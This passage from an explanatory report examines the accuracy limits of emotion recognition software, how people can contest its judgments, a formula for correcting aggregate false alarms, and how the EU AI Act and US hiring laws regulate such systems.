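Customers and the people they assess usually have none of this information. If a vendor keeps its training data secret, an outside tester cannot rule out that the test faces were in it. If the vendor also keeps its own tests secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a "95% accurate" system was tested on actors in a studio or tired employees in an office.

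Products that run on a vendor's servers can also change without the customer noticing. Suppose an update to the distress software means it wrongly flags 15% of calm students instead of 10%. The college would get 165 flags instead of 116, and could easily conclude that distress had risen by 42%. A customer could detect the change by regularly running the same recordings through the software, but not if the contract doesn't allow such tests or the vendor withdraws the service, as Microsoft did.

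The person being judged has the weakest position. Microsoft advises customers of its face recognition service to include human review and to help people who believe a result is wrong. That advice works for identity because a passport can show who someone is, but no document can show whether an applicant was anxious at a given moment. If "anxious" means that the applicant felt anxious, their own account is the best evidence, but if it means that most observers would call the face anxious, they could show the recording to other people. Applicants who don't know which meaning the vendor intends can't tell what evidence would count.

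A competency score is even harder to dispute. An applicant who gets a low score for dependability, for example, cannot tell whether it came from an answer, a glance away from the camera or the lighting. Commonly used saliency maps would not resolve this, because they show at most which parts of an image influenced a network's output. A human reviewer who sees only the score is no better able to spot a mistake than the applicant, and in the assessment that ORCAA described, no one reviewed the lowest-ranked applicants.

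### Aggregate use, consent, safety and assistance

Some uses never judge individuals. A call centre might want to know only what share of its callers are angry, and random errors matter less in a large total. But false alarms don't cancel out. In the college example, the software flags 11.6% of students when only 2% are distressed. The true share can be recovered with a correction:

$$\hat b=\frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

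Here $p$ is the share of people the software flags, $r$ is the share of distressed people it flags, $f$ is the share of calm people it flags, and $\hat b$ is the estimated share who are distressed. With $p=0.116$, $r=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, the formula gives the correct 2%. But if poor lighting raises the real false-alarm rate to 12% and the college still uses 10%, the estimate rises to nearly 4.5%. The accuracy of aggregate results depends on how well the operator knows the error rates, which again requires a field evaluation. Aggregate results are safer for comparing two versions of an advertisement shown to similar people under the same conditions, because the errors should be about the same for both.

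Consent addresses an objection about privacy but does not reduce the error rate. It is also weak when people have reason to fear the consequences of refusing. An applicant who needs the job will probably click "agree", and an employee may fear that refusing will look suspicious. Consent means more when someone chooses a mood-tracking watch and is the only person who sees its readings, since they can compare the readings with how they feel.

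Driver monitoring is better justified, but mostly for detecting tiredness. Long eye closures and a falling head directly affect whether a driver can see the road, and researchers can check drowsiness alarms against steering errors or recordings of brain activity. Success at detecting tiredness may not extend to emotions, as the failure to detect passengers' unease in automated cars suggests.

Assistive tools may use the same error-prone software in a setting where mistakes do less harm. A blind man who is told that his friend is smiling can also listen to her voice and ask how she feels. The tool is more useful to him if it reports "smiling" and lets him judge whether she is happy. Microsoft's announcement does not include measurements of how often such descriptions are right, and the friend may not have agreed to the analysis.

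### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data, which includes facial images. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classes pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions. Under the draft, detecting a smile or a frown counts as emotion recognition only if the system uses it to infer an emotion. A system that infers anger is still covered if its vendor calls the anger an "angry attitude".

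Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 5*). According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Commission guidelines extend "workplace" to hiring and "education" to admissions, and define the exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers only certified medical devices, so it does not allow monitoring staff for stress or burnout. Employers can use the safety exception to protect life and health, but not to protect property or prevent fraud.

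Most other uses are lawful but count as "high-risk", so the companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them ("deployers") have extra duties.

| Use | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger by webcam and voice | Banned |
| A call centre infers customers' anger from their voices | High-risk |
| Stadium cameras screen individual concertgoers for aggression | High-risk |
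| A police body camera flags people as likely to fight | High-risk |
| A car camera detects a drowsy driver | Outside the definition |
| A broadcaster counts how often its presenters smile | Outside the definition |

The first example comes from *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, and the others come from the Commission's draft guidelines. The German page also lists systems that monitor students' attention as banned, although attention is not among the emotions that the Act names. A tool like Cloud Brain would thus be mostly unlawful in a European classroom, whatever its accuracy. HireVue's old facial scoring is a less obvious case because "dependability" is not an emotion, but the ban would apply if the software inferred emotions to produce that score.

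The Act's stated reasons for caution are the three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues identified in their 2019 review, which apply to customers' faces as much as to employees'. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Act singles out workplaces and schools mainly because of the imbalance of power there. The ban would therefore cover even a perfectly accurate system in those settings, and shops may still be allowed to use an inaccurate one.

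### When the duties apply

An amending law changed the dates when it came into force in July 2026. The table follows the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and, for the duty to inform people, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban in workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 |
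| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk requirements for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the high-risk requirements, but not from the ban, unless their design changes significantly after that date. If retraining a network does not count as a significant change, an older product may never have to comply with those requirements.

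The European Commission's *Article 50* requires deployers to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating, at the latest when they are first exposed to it. The notice does not have to include an error rate or the label a person received. Systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes are exempt, so people filmed by a police body camera might never learn that a system had classified their emotions. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

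The high-risk requirements deal with accuracy more directly. Article 15 of the Act requires suppliers to state a system's accuracy, and the measure they used, in its instructions. If that figure is a benchmark score, a deployer will still have to find out how many false alarms to expect from its own cameras. The amending law also gives emotion recognition its own code in the list for appointing notified bodies, which are outside organisations that check whether high-risk systems comply. These bodies could independently examine some suppliers' tests.

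### Hiring laws in the United States

Two American laws on hiring tools require disclosure but not accuracy. The Illinois law on AI video interviews, which Zuloaga says HireVue supported, requires employers to tell applicants about the analysis, explain in general terms how it works and get their consent. New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools and a public summary of the results. The audit compares how often different groups pass or score well. An employer could comply with both laws while using facial scores that are unrelated to job performance.
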